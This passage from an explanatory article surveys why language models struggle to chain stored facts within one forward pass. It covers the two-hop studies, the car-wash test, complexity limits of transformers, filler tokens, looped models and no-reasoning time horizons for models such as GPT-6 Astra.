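The newer methods always applied the edit when the subject was called by another name. They correctly answered about half of the questions that start from the edited fact and continue to another, but none of those that start elsewhere and lead to the edited fact. Logical consequences, such as the new sibling now having Prince as a sibling, were correct at most about a quarter of the time. *ChainEdit* (2025) calls logical consequences the most challenging category, although the zero scores in the table are lower.

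Editing is a crude intervention, so some of these failures may come from the editing tools and be weak evidence about ordinary training. The sample also came from the part of the benchmark where such errors are most likely. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) uses rules to draw up a set of related facts and then edits them jointly. This improves results, but a finite set cannot guarantee correct answers about facts outside it. The method stores more of the consequences rather than getting the model to derive them. In their original tests, Cohen and colleagues found that a simpler remedy, stating the new fact in the prompt, scored better than any of the editing methods they tried.

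### Russ, Hay and Showing

A two-hop question asks for a fact about something that it describes without naming. That unnamed thing is called the bridge entity, like John Lennon in the question about *Imagine*. By 2023, researchers had found that models often failed such questions despite knowing both facts. However, real-world questions are poor evidence of whether a model can combine facts. Many pages mention *Imagine* and Yoko Ono together, so a model can get the right answer without identifying Lennon.

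Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, avoided this problem by inventing people. They wrote 693 triplets, each made up of a person, their spouse and the spouse's city of birth. Russ, Hay and Showing come from their data. For 450 triplets, the training text included both the single facts and the two-hop question, answered with and without written steps, so that the models could learn what such questions require. For the other 243, it included only the single facts, each in 30 paraphrases. They then tested whether the models could answer two-hop questions about those 243.

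The team trained Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on this material. All four recalled the single facts. They could combine them when they wrote out the steps, but did no better than chance when they didn't. For the two open models, the team could also measure the probability given to the correct city. It was about the same as for a city taken at random from another question, so these models had made no measurable progress towards the answer.

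The same study found several conditions under which composition works:

- **Facts learned together.** When both facts about a triplet always appeared in the same training document, Llama answered some two-hop questions without written steps.
- **Facts in the prompt.** Llama also succeeded some of the time without any extra training, when the prompt contained both facts mixed in with ten other triplets.
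- **One familiar fact.** The team taught Llama that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, for example, and asked who created that person's favourite language. Across 17 sets of such facts, it answered about 20% of the questions.

The first of these is weaker evidence of reasoning than it looks. If "Russ" and "Showing" appear in one document, training can link them directly, and the model may skip Hay. When both facts are in the prompt, the model can attend to them together and doesn't have to retrieve either from its parameters. The Scala experiment is the clearest proof that models can combine separately learned facts, because no document had connected the fictional person with the language's creator. But it also shows that they do so unreliably. Llama recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the familiar ones, so it would have scored near 65% if it had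 always combined the facts it recalled.

### Found too late, or in the wrong form

One explanation for these failures is that the model finds the first fact too late to look up the second. A forward pass goes through the layers once, in order, and earlier work suggests that each fact is stored mostly in a few neighbouring layers. Suppose the link from *Imagine* to Lennon is in layer 20 and the link from Lennon to Ono is in layer 10. By the time the model finds Lennon, it has already passed the layer where it could have looked up his wife. Eden Biran and colleagues reported in 2024 that models often identify the bridge entity (here, Lennon) but do not use it in later layers. Writing "John Lennon" down solves this, because the next forward pass starts again at the first layer with his name in the input.

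However, if facts landed in random layers, the first would come before the second about half the time, and models should get roughly half of these questions right. They get fewer right than that. Balesni and colleagues also tested the account by training the first facts into the lower layers of Llama and the second facts into higher ones, but the model still failed. They then trained layer 10 to represent the bridge entity, which the model learned to do only for the people in its training data.

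A suspected reason models fail to combine two facts they have learned is that the bridge entity, which links the facts, is in the wrong form. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, it only has to produce "Hay" as an output. When it learns where Hay was born, it receives "Hay" as an input. To answer the two-hop question of where Russ's spouse was born in one pass, it must use the output of the first lookup as the input to the second, and learning each fact separately doesn't train it to do this.

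Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found support for this idea in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, where they trained a small eight-layer model from scratch on made-up symbols. The training data included every fact on its own, but only some facts also appeared in two-hop questions. After long training, the model could answer new two-hop questions if the second fact had served as the second step in a two-hop training question, whether or not the first fact had appeared in one. If the second fact had only appeared alone, accuracy stayed near chance.

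The team then looked inside the model and found that by layer 5 it had correctly identified the bridge entity, even for the questions it failed. On single-fact questions, the answer was also present by layer 5, and the remaining layers did little more than convert it into a word. Those upper layers had therefore never had to look up these facts, and could not do so when a two-hop question required it. To fix this, Zhang and colleagues made the top four layers share parameters with the bottom four, so that the second half of the pass could repeat any lookup the first half could do. This looped model generalised to all the question types.

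Other experiments show the same asymmetry. Edited facts worked about half the time as the first step of a chain and never as the second. In the Scala experiment, the new fact also came first and the familiar one second. These experiments differ in almost every other respect, but we would expect a new fact to work only at the start of a chain if the upper layers need practice with each fact.

*Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) questions whether large models carry out successive hops in successive layers. Looping does not reliably fix the problem. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (2026) found that looped models still failed on unpractised facts when the training text had 2 or 4 two-hop sentences per single fact. Earlier successes had used about 7 and 13 such sentences per fact.

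### What more data and larger models repair

If models lack practice, one could add it to the training text. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, using 100,000 invented people with attributes such as a birthday, an employer, a friend and an enemy. A small model trained on their separate biographies recalled 97% of the individual facts but answered only about 1% of questions like "When was Zinedine's closest friend born?"

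The team then added two-hop statements about one group of people, in nine combinations of formats. The best combination raised accuracy on new questions about that group to 76%. Accuracy for everyone else remained at 1–2%, regardless of format. On three-hop questions, accuracy stayed at about 1–2% even for the first group.

Accuracy depended heavily on the wording of the added text. It stayed at 2% when the sentences named the friend as the link to the birthday, but rose to 54% when they left the name out. The model seems to have learned only what resembled the test question, which doesn't name the friend. This is a little surprising, since naming the friend makes the reasoning easier to follow. Karmim and colleagues conclude that the models learned associations about particular people, not a general way of combining facts.

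Their models had at most 774 million parameters, and size does help to some extent. A November 2026 instalment of *Physics of Language Models* tested two-hop questions about birth years. The ability to answer them emerged only in the largest runs, with 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens of training text. Even in those runs, 500 tokens of background text removed most of the advantage over guessing, although the models could recall single facts almost perfectly. On real-world questions, Balesni and colleagues found signs that the gap between answering with and without written steps narrows in larger models. The strongest models of 2026 can chain two or more real-world facts without writing anything.

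It is hard to tell how much of that improvement comes from better reasoning. Larger models train on more text, which states more consequences outright and gives more practice with famous names. Work on the inner mechanisms of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Balesni and colleagues cite, found real two-hop reasoning alongside shortcuts in the same model. A model may therefore answer a question about a famous singer's spouse better than one about an obscure singer's spouse, even if it knows all the facts in both cases.

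### Walk or drive?

Putting the facts in the prompt, or letting the model write out its steps, removes many of these failures. In the passport case, only the expiry date is in the prompt, while the six-month rule is stored in the model's parameters. Models can miss an implication even when the prompt supplies everything except a premise so obvious that nobody would think to state it.

The best-known example spread on social media in February 2026. Someone wants to wash their car, the car wash is 50 metres away, and they ask whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. All four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking.

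In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Felix Wunderlich of Opper, a company that sells access to language models, reports putting the question to 53 models ten times each. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4 were right every time. GPT-5 was right seven times, Kimi K2.5 five times and Gemini 2.5 Pro four times. Thirty-three models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were never right. Of 10,000 people given the same two options, 71.5% chose to drive.

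Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking to the car wash and then driving the car through it. Perplexity's Sonar at first recommended driving, arguing that walking burns calories and producing food causes pollution. In the ten later runs it made the same argument but recommended walking each time.

Reasoning before the answer helps some models a lot and others hardly at all:

| Test | Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
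|---|---|---|---|
| Car wash, ten runs (Wunderlich) | Grok 4.1 | 0 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Car wash, one run per setting | GPT-5.2, 5.3 and 5.5 | wrong | right |
| Car wash, one run per setting | GPT-5.4 | wrong | wrong |
| Car wash, one run per setting | Qwen3.6-Plus | wrong | wrong |
| 100 brainteasers | GPT-5.4 | 70.7% | 74.0% |
| 100 brainteasers | Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.3% | 80.3% |

The single runs come from *The Carwash Test, Part II*, for which chorrocks tested the ordinary consumer apps in May 2026. One run is weak evidence about a model that might be right half the time, as Kimi K2.5 was. The brainteasers come from *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) and include whether to walk or sail to a dock to have one's boat repaired. They test a broader range of problems, but there are only five questions of each type, so a reported drop of 20 points on one type could come from a single question. The paper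 also reports 300 responses per model, which doesn't match ten runs of 100 questions. The evidence supports the conclusion that reasoning can correct the car-wash answer, but the estimate of a general benefit of about three points is shaky.

### A consideration among others

Li and colleagues, who scored pairs of questions with and without a hidden constraint, also examined how the distance affects the answer. They took seven open-weight models and varied the distance $d$ from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For each distance they computed

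$$s(d)=\log p(\text{walk})-\log p(\text{drive})$$

which is positive when the model prefers walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near. For the car wash, $s(d)$ should be negative at every distance, because the car has to come along however short the trip.

The results instead looked like this:

$$s_{\text{car wash}}(d)\approx s_{\text{coffee}}(d)+\delta$$

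Here $\delta$ is a roughly constant negative number. The models gave some weight to the need to bring the car, but their choice still depended on distance in much the same way as for coffee. Six of the seven preferred walking at short range and switched to driving only between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, correctly chose to drive even at 10 metres, but its curve had the same shape, and it was right because it barely favoured walking even for coffee.

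This describes the pattern in the answers and doesn't reveal the mechanism inside the model, but it fits the wider results. In the team's 100 pairs, ten models chose correctly 73% of the time when an object had to be present, well below their scores for other constraints. GPT-5.4 scored 47%. Asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on one's car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. Adding a clause that stated the missing premise raised scores by up to 16 points for the models that tended to overlook it.

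Other models identify the problem but comply anyway. Wu and colleagues tested models with requests that included carrying water in a slotted spoon and lighting a lighter 50 metres under water. GLM-5.1 handled the requests correctly in 27.1% of cases. In another 44.0% it identified the obstacle but still complied, as did Claude Opus 4.7 in 13.5% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 21.7%. Models failed more often when requests contained more numbers. Telling a model to check feasibility first helped considerably. Requiring a formal verdict on feasibility helped less, and the team suspects that models sometimes wrote the verdict as a formality and then ignored it.

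### Getting the model to state the goal

*Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 never passed the car-wash question in 20 attempts with a bare prompt. Instructions to set out the situation, task, action and result before answering raised its score to 85%. Information about the user's car and where it was parked raised it only to 30%. The instructions make the model write down what the trip is for, and the model can then use that in the rest of its response.

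This success did not reliably carry over to longer prompts. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed all 100 trials when given the same instructions on their own, but between 0% and 30% of trials when the instructions were part of a longer prompt of the kind companies use in their products.

A higher score may also mean only that the model has become more likely to say "drive". Li and colleagues used their paired questions to test three prompts, including a plain instruction to think step by step, on four models. Selectivity rose by more than chance could explain in only one of the twelve combinations of prompt and model, and the gain was about 0.04. The models ran at their default reasoning settings, so some of them were probably already thinking step by step.

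## How much reasoning fits before the first word

A model that answers immediately has one forward pass to find the first word of its answer. Suppose someone asks for a one-word answer to this question: which chemical element has an atomic number equal to the number of letters in the name of the capital of the country where the composer of *Boléro* was born? The reasoning goes from *Boléro* to Ravel, France, Paris, the number five and then boron. Each step after the first needs the result of the previous one, and the model has to complete all five before writing "boron".

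Answering in a full sentence would be easier. If the reply can start with "Ravel came from France", the later forward passes can use the country's name. The limit is therefore tightest for one-word answers, which many of the experiments on it require.

### One layer after another

Each layer updates the lists of numbers for all positions in the text at the same time, using only the output of the layer below, so a result computed in one layer can't be used until the next. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Ceiling of a Task* that information can therefore travel at most $L$ steps in one forward pass of a model with $L$ layers. A longer prompt gives the model more positions to process in parallel, but no more steps.

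Lookups that don't depend on one another can share a layer. A model naming the composers of ten pieces can in principle find all ten at once, and a wider layer, with longer lists and more parameters, has room for more such lookups. Visa rules and regional dishes are also independent, which is part of the reason breadth comes easily. A wider layer helps much less with the *Boléro* question, because the model needs the country before it can look up the capital. A researcher tested several recent models without written reasoning and found that they were better at adding up the answers to separate questions than at following a chain of equally many facts, although he had expected a bigger difference.

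Writing notes before answering gives a model more sequential steps. The larger version of DeepSeek-V4 performs 61 layer computations in sequence to give an immediate one-word answer, and about 61,000 if it first writes a thousand tokens of notes.

### What written steps add, in theory

Nearly all language models are transformers, which are networks with the attention and feed-forward layers described earlier. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out which problems a transformer can solve with a given number of written steps.

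Two puzzles illustrate their results. In the first, the task is to say where each of five cups ends up, given a list of shuffles. In the second, it is to say whether a passenger can get from one station to another, given a map of one-way railway lines.

Without written steps, a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve either puzzle for inputs of every length, whatever its parameters. It still cannot solve the railway puzzle if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, which means about 20 steps for a million tokens. With about one step per shuffle, it can follow the cups by writing down their new arrangement each time. It can solve the railway puzzle if the number of steps grows with the square of the input's length.

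The formal version uses the complexity class $\mathsf{TC}^0$, which contains the problems that can be solved by circuits of logic gates whose depth stays the same however long the input is, and whose number of gates grows only polynomially with input length. The circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1. A forward pass fits this description, so a transformer that answers at once can only solve problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey, reports that essentially all known results about transformers without written reasoning tend to place them in this class.

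Now let $n$ be the length of the input and $t(n)$ the number of tokens the transformer may write before it answers. Let $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ be the set of yes-or-no problems that some transformer can solve under that allowance. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that

$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))\;\subseteq\;\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))\;\subseteq\;\mathsf{SPACE}(t(n)+\log n)$$

$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n))$ contains the problems that a Turing machine, the standard idealised computer, can solve in a number of steps proportional to $t(n)$. $\mathsf{SPACE}(t(n))$ contains the problems it can solve with an amount of memory proportional to $t(n)$.

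The first inclusion holds because a transformer can simulate a Turing machine by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records the symbol the machine wrote and the direction it moved, and attention later retrieves the last symbol written at the machine's current position. The second inclusion holds because a computer simulating the transformer needs to store only the tokens written so far, plus a small amount of working memory that it reuses for each forward pass.

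A separate bound covers time. Imitating $t(n)$ written steps takes a Turing machine roughly $(n+t(n))^2$ steps, and the square of a polynomial is still a polynomial. Together with the first inclusion, this gives an exact answer for polynomial allowances:

$$\bigcup_{c}\mathsf{CoT}(n^c)=\mathsf{P}$$

Here $\mathsf{P}$ is the set of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. It includes most of what people call practical computation, though a polynomial number of forward passes through a large model may be far too many to run in practice.

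These are theorems about an idealised transformer. The limits assume that the precision of its numbers grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. The positive results assume more:

- attention splits evenly among the best-matching positions and ignores all others ("saturated" attention);
- a position can attend to earlier positions but not to itself;
- each layer can pick out part of its input before rescaling it, which is a slight generalisation of the usual design ("projected pre-norm").

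The claim that the two puzzles lie outside $\mathsf{TC}^0$ also rests on standard conjectures in complexity theory. Saying that a transformer "can" solve a problem means only that suitable parameters exist, and Merrill and Sabharwal point out that training may never find them.

### How far a fixed depth goes

The theorems are about inputs of unlimited length, but the *Boléro* question has five steps. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) studies how long an input a given number of layers can handle.

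For the cups it is surprisingly long, because a transformer does not have to apply the shuffles one at a time. It can combine the first shuffle with the second while it combines the third with the fourth, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Sixteen shuffles take four rounds. The construction needs

$$4\lceil\log_2 n\rceil+5$$

layers for $n$ shuffles, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 61 layers, that is enough for 16,384 of them.

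Merrill and Sabharwal then trained ordinary transformers on 100 million shuffle sequences and recorded how far into a sequence each one stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that length took about 4.8 extra layers, while doubling the width added only about seven shuffles. On their fitted lines, a model with 6 layers and a width of 512 numbers manages about 23 shuffles, and one with 24 layers manages about 310. To reach 310 by width alone, the 6-layer model would need a width of roughly $2^{49}$ numbers, although that is much too far beyond the data to take literally.

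A model can complete far fewer steps in the same number of layers when each step requires recalling a stored fact. The pairing trick works because the model can combine the third and fourth shuffles before it knows where the cups are, and five cups have only 120 arrangements. To combine "the country where he was born" and "the capital of" in the same way, it would need the result ready for every composer the question might be about. Studies of two-hop questions found that ordinary training doesn't reliably supply such combinations. So for a question like the *Boléro* one, the model mostly has to take the steps in order.

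### Filler tokens

Adding filler tokens, which have no useful content, between the question and the answer gives a model more computation without letting it write any reasoning. The filler could be the numbers from 1 to 300, for example. The model computes a separate list of numbers for each filler token at every layer, and the position that produces the answer can attend to all of the filler tokens. This adds width to the computation but no depth. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in their 2025 paper that a fixed-depth transformer stays within $\mathsf{TC}^0$ even if the amount of filler grows polynomially with the input length.

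He and colleagues proved a version of this that applies to any particular model, whatever its training. They define the ceiling of a task as the best accuracy that any circuit of a given constant depth and polynomial size can reach on it:

$$\text{ceiling}=\sup_{C}\;\Pr_{x}\big[\,C(x)=y(x)\,\big]$$

where $x$ is a random input, $y(x)$ the right answer and $C$ ranges over the circuits. If someone deletes a model's notes and puts filler or a restatement of the question in their place, its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. For long lists of shuffles the ceiling is no better than guessing. The team's small transformers solved every length they tried when they could use their notes and fell to chance when the notes were gone.

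The team also erased the notes of open-weight reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME. Accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences of the notes did not lower accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the notes. Nobody knows the ceiling for these problems, and a model trained to rely on long notes may do badly without them for reasons unrelated to depth. We therefore can't tell from the drop how many of the problems need a long sequence of steps.

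Filler sometimes helps a good deal. On questions that chain real facts, counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 46% to 60% with two hops and from 18% to 34% with three. GPT-4 scored about 10% with two hops. For GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model from 2026, 500 filler tokens added about 12 points to a score of 77% on competition mathematics and about 4 points on a set of hard science questions. On one other benchmark, ten filler tokens lowered its score by 14 points.

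This doesn't contradict the theorems, which limit what a model could do if it made perfect use of its layers. Real models probably waste many of them. With extra positions, a model might try several candidates at once, or find a fact at one position that it missed at another.

### Looped transformers

A looped transformer runs the text through the same layers more than once in a single forward pass. Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open-weight model from July 2026, uses its 22 layers twice, so each token passes through a layer 44 times. Unlike filler, looping adds depth. The model does about as much computation as one with 44 separate layers but has far fewer parameters to store.

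Loops can also be more efficient than written notes. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that a transformer can solve both the cup puzzle and the railway puzzle if the number of loops grows with the logarithm of the input's length. If it wrote that many tokens instead of looping, it would stay within $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

Their solution to the railway puzzle works by doubling. Write $B_\ell(i,j)$ for the statement that a passenger can get from station $i$ to station $j$ using at most $2^\ell$ lines. Each loop then applies the rule

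$$B_{\ell+1}(i,j)\iff \text{for some station }k,\; B_\ell(i,k)\text{ and }B_\ell(k,j)$$

With 128 stations, no route needs more than 127 lines, so seven loops are enough. The transformer has 17 layers before the loop, 2 inside it and 1 after it, for a total depth of $17+2\times7+1=32$. It also uses $128^3$ filler tokens, or about 2.1 million, to record whether the two halves of the journey exist for every set of $i$, $k$ and $j$. The construction needs these tokens to make use of the extra depth, although filler cannot replace depth.

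Looping can work very well in practice when a network is trained for one kind of puzzle. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Liu, 2026) reports a looped network with only 7 million parameters that solved 97.9% of a set of very hard sudokus and kept improving past 20,000 steps. Ordinary looped networks are less stable because later loops can overwrite correct deductions or undo a finished solution. The new network learns how much of each update to accept.

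### "Think Fast"

None of this shows how much reasoning a real model does before its first word. A June 2026 study called "Think Fast" estimated this amount in human working time. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, summarises the results.

The team tested 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026), on 43 benchmarks that included mathematics, coding, factual knowledge and the use of software tools. Prompts and restrictions on the output kept the models from writing any reasoning before answering. The team also estimated how long each question would take a person with a calculator, pen and paper. Some benchmarks came with human times, the team ran small trials for others, and Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest after seeing examples of human times.

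For each model, the team fitted a logistic curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time. One can write the curve as

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{b}}$$

where $p(t)$ is the chance of success on a question that takes a person time $t$. At $t=h$ the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the model's time horizon. The exponent $b$ sets how quickly success falls off. If $b$ is 1, for instance, the model gets a quarter of the questions that take three times as long as its horizon.

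GPT-5.5 had the longest horizon, at about 3 minutes, but the interval runs from under a minute to about an hour. Across all the models, the horizon doubled every 373 days (95% interval 167 to 691 days). Extending the central trend gives about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030. Horizons for software tasks where models can reason and use tools have doubled about twice as fast.

As a check, the team replaced human time with the number of reasoning tokens an older model, o3-mini, used in its shortest successful attempt out of eight at each question. By this measure, GPT-5.5's horizon was about 1,500 tokens, and the doubling time was 437 days, with an interval of 341 to 571. This interval is narrower than the one based on human time partly because the team included uncertainty about the human times but not about the token counts. The two measures roughly agree, which is reassuring. The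 trend also held when the team kept only questions with measured human times.

A model with a 3-minute horizon may perform fewer dependent steps than a person would in 3 minutes. Some questions test recall, and a person may need several minutes to work out something the model has memorised. Other questions split into parts that a wide network can handle in parallel while a person takes them one by one. On the other hand, reasoning models rarely have to answer in one word, and being forced to may lower their scores. Ward and colleagues treat their estimates as a lower bound on what models can do without written reasoning.

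### GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, researchers ran GPT-6 Astra on 37 of the same benchmarks. It beat or equalled GPT-5.5 on most of them, often by a wide margin, but the improvement was very uneven:

| Benchmark, without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup chains of up to ten hops | 63% | 100% |
| ARC-AGI-1 (visual pattern puzzles) | 28% | 92% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
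| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| Crosswords | 14% | 24% |
| KenKen (arithmetic grid puzzles) | 3% | 15% |

The method that produced the 3-minute figure does not work well for Astra. Astra scored at least 98% on ten benchmarks, and the suite has too few long questions to show where it would start to fail. It also failed most of the sudokus and KenKens, which take a person much less time than some of the questions it got right. A single curve fitted to both results is almost flat. On the 31 benchmarks with short answers, the best fit has a horizon of 2.5 hours and an exponent $b$ of 0.276. That curve gives Astra an 80% chance of answering a one-minute question correctly and a 33% chance on a 32-hour one, which is hard to believe. Resampling the data gave an uncertainty interval for the horizon that starts at 13 minutes and has no meaningful upper end.

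The researchers got a more sensible estimate by adding ten imaginary benchmarks, with tasks that would take a person between 2 and 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would score zero on all of them. This brought the estimate down to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to 1 hour. They believe the true horizon is in that range and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. When they instead left out the benchmarks that Astra had nearly solved, the estimate was about 9 minutes, which is probably too low because this method discards the model's best results.

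The estimate depends heavily on the imaginary tasks. If the shortest take 2 hours, a single benchmark gives an estimate of about 1.1 hours and twenty give 16 minutes. The researchers argue that some tasks must be too long for Astra to do without notes, which is surely right for a 32-hour task but much less clear for a 2-hour one. A critic pointed out that nobody had shown that Astra would get zero on 2-hour tasks, and that its record on the longest real questions made a success rate near one half quite plausible. He thinks Astra has no well-defined horizon because its success doesn't fall along such a curve, and that the most one can say is that the figure would be above 8 minutes.

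The critic has the better of this argument. The top of the range comes mostly from the assumption of zero scores, and only longer benchmarks can replace it. Even the idea of a single horizon fits Astra poorly. Sixteen benchmarks gave a usable horizon of their own, and these ranged from about 15 seconds for KenKen to over 2 hours, with a median of about 4 minutes. (That median leaves out everything Astra had nearly solved.)

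Sudoku is hard to solve in a few steps because each digit limits what can go elsewhere, so a hard grid takes a long series of deductions that depend on one another. Liu's tiny network solves such grids with thousands of loops, while Astra has to fill in its answer after very few. The lookup chains also depend on earlier steps, but the model presumably finds every link in the question and doesn't have to recall anything or try out alternatives.

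### Adding one step at a time

Time horizons measured in human minutes don't show how many dependent steps a model can take. To test this, a researcher wrote 24 new questions, many of them chains of facts, and asked both GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, each question at least 20 times. The models had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's software reported no reasoning tokens for any of the answers. The researcher put the correct answers on a separate web page instead of in the forum post about the test, so that language models would not be trained on them there.

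One chain ends in the same way as the *Boléro* question. It starts with Albert Einstein and asks for the city where he was born, the longest river through that city, the last capital on the river before the sea, the inventor who gave his name to that capital's airport, the number of letters in the inventor's surname, and the element with that atomic number. Shorter versions give away the first few results:

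| What the question gives outright | Steps left | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital | 3 | 30% | 100% |
| The river | 4 | 0% | 70% |
| The city | 5 | 4% | 62% |
| Only Einstein's name | 6 | 0% | 20% |

The middle two versions had 50 attempts per model and the others had 20. The drop from 70% to 62% means 31 right answers instead of 35, which could easily be chance, but the overall decline is too large to be chance.

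Its last step is the most informative. Einstein's birthplace must be one of the better-known facts in the chain, and Astra almost certainly knows it, yet having to recall it cut the score from 62% to 20%. If each step had its own independent chance of failing, such an easy one should have barely lowered the score. It looks more as if the extra step pushed the later ones into such high layers that the model ran out of layers to complete them. This is one chain with 20 attempts at its longest version, so it would be good to test for the same pattern in a few hundred others.

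These questions also show that we can learn little about chains of facts from the figures in minutes. A person who knew all six facts could answer the longest version in under 2 minutes, which is well below every estimate of Astra's horizon.

### Why Astra improved

Astra solved competition problems that take people half an hour, whereas earlier models had horizons of 2 or 3 minutes. This jump raised the suspicion that the test problems were in Astra's training data. Competition problems circulate widely, so memorization may well have raised that score, but it can't explain the results on the chained questions, which didn't exist before the test. The training data might have contained a shortcut through part of a chain, such as a page that mentions both the river and the airport, but the collapse in performance at six steps suggests that Astra was mostly working through the steps in order.

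A second possible explanation is looping. The news site The Information reported just before the release that Astra is a looped transformer, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the depth of computation in the company's current models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. At first this seems to count against looping. Twice the depth should allow at most about twice as many steps, but Astra completes five hops most of the time, while GPT-4 struggled with two.

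However, loops may do more than add depth. The two-hop experiments suggested that upper layers often cannot look up facts that lower layers can, and that reusing the lower layers' parameters higher up can help even without any extra layers. A loop in a large model would give it such a second chance at every stored fact. It would also carry the whole list of numbers into the next round, where a written token carries only one word. (Later experiments found that looping does not always fix the problem, so this is a plausible mechanism and no more.)

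The third explanation is that Astra is simply better at predicting text, and reasons better in one pass as a result. Developers measure prediction by perplexity, which is low when a model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next. In logarithms it is

$$\log(\text{perplexity})=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

for a text of $N$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_N$. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that tracking this number is key to understanding progress in AI, and published it for a series of OpenAI's models. The timing fits. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that log-perplexity on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. An OpenAI study from the same month, *What affects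 chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026), reports that lower perplexity improves reasoning without written steps, and that some changes to the architecture do too.

Small gains in reliability at each step can make a model much more likely to complete a chain. If a model gets each of five steps right 80% of the time, it completes the chain 33% of the time, and at 95% per step it completes it 77% of the time. A model that predicts text better has probably stored rare facts more firmly and found more efficient ways to combine them, so general improvement could turn a score near zero into a respectable one. Some critics reply that "better prediction" describes the improvement but doesn't explain what inside the model lets it retrieve a fact, use it and retrieve another before its final layer.

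That criticism is fair, but looping can itself improve prediction. In *Mixture-of-Loops Transformer*, Bai (2026) trained looped models on 400 billion tokens and found that they predicted text better than comparable models without loops. The smallest looped model predicted text as well as its unlooped counterpart with about 1.7 times less training text. If Astra does loop, part of its lower perplexity may come from the loops. Separating the effect of looping from that of better prediction would require training a looped and an unlooped model to the same perplexity, then testing both on chains of facts that nobody had written down before.

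## Writing the answer in a single draft

A reply longer than one word lets a model do some of its reasoning before stating its conclusion, but many replies state the conclusion first.

### The verdict becomes a premise

Suppose a woman's flight lands at 14:10 and her train leaves the city at 15:00. She tells a chatbot that border control takes about 30 minutes and the bus to the station another 35, and asks whether she will catch the train. The chatbot begins its reply with "Yes, you should make it", then adds that the buses are frequent, the station is small and easy to find, and trains there often leave a few minutes late. All of this may be true, but she will reach the station at 15:15, 15 minutes after the train is due to leave. If the chatbot had added up the times first, its reply would have included 15:15 before the verdict, and "no" would have been by far the most likely next word.

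Once "Yes" is in the text, the model predicts what usually follows a yes. In the human writing it trained on, a yes is mostly followed by reasons in favour, and rarely by a calculation that proves it wrong.

In theory, the order shouldn't matter. Let $q$ be the question, $a$ the answer and $r$ the reasoning. The rules of probability allow either order:

$$P(a,r\mid q)=P(a\mid q)\,P(r\mid q,a)=P(r\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,r)$$

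A model whose predictions were perfectly consistent would be equally accurate both ways. But to give the answer first, it needs

$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_r P(r\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,r)$$

which is a sum over every line of reasoning it might have written. It has to approximate this sum within the limits of a single forward pass. An explanation that comes afterwards is too late to help.

### Verdict first or explanation first

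A well-known example is the question of whether 9.11 is greater than 9.9. *Order Matters in Hallucination* (2024) reports that Claude got it right when it reasoned first and wrong when the prompt told it to give the answer first.

Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Out of Order*, compared the two orders on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-7B, which writes from left to right, lost up to 67% of its accuracy when the answer had to come first, and then solved only about 23% of a set of grade-school maths problems. LLaDA, a diffusion model, solved about 55% of them in either order. At each step LLaDA fixes the tokens it is most confident about, so it can fill in the reasoning before the answer that stands above it. When the team gave it formulas to calculate, it fixed the answer to $X+Y+Z$ after about 10 of 256 steps, and the answer to $(X-Y\times Z)\times W$ after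 about 203. (The wait didn't make it good at the harder formula, which it got right only once.)

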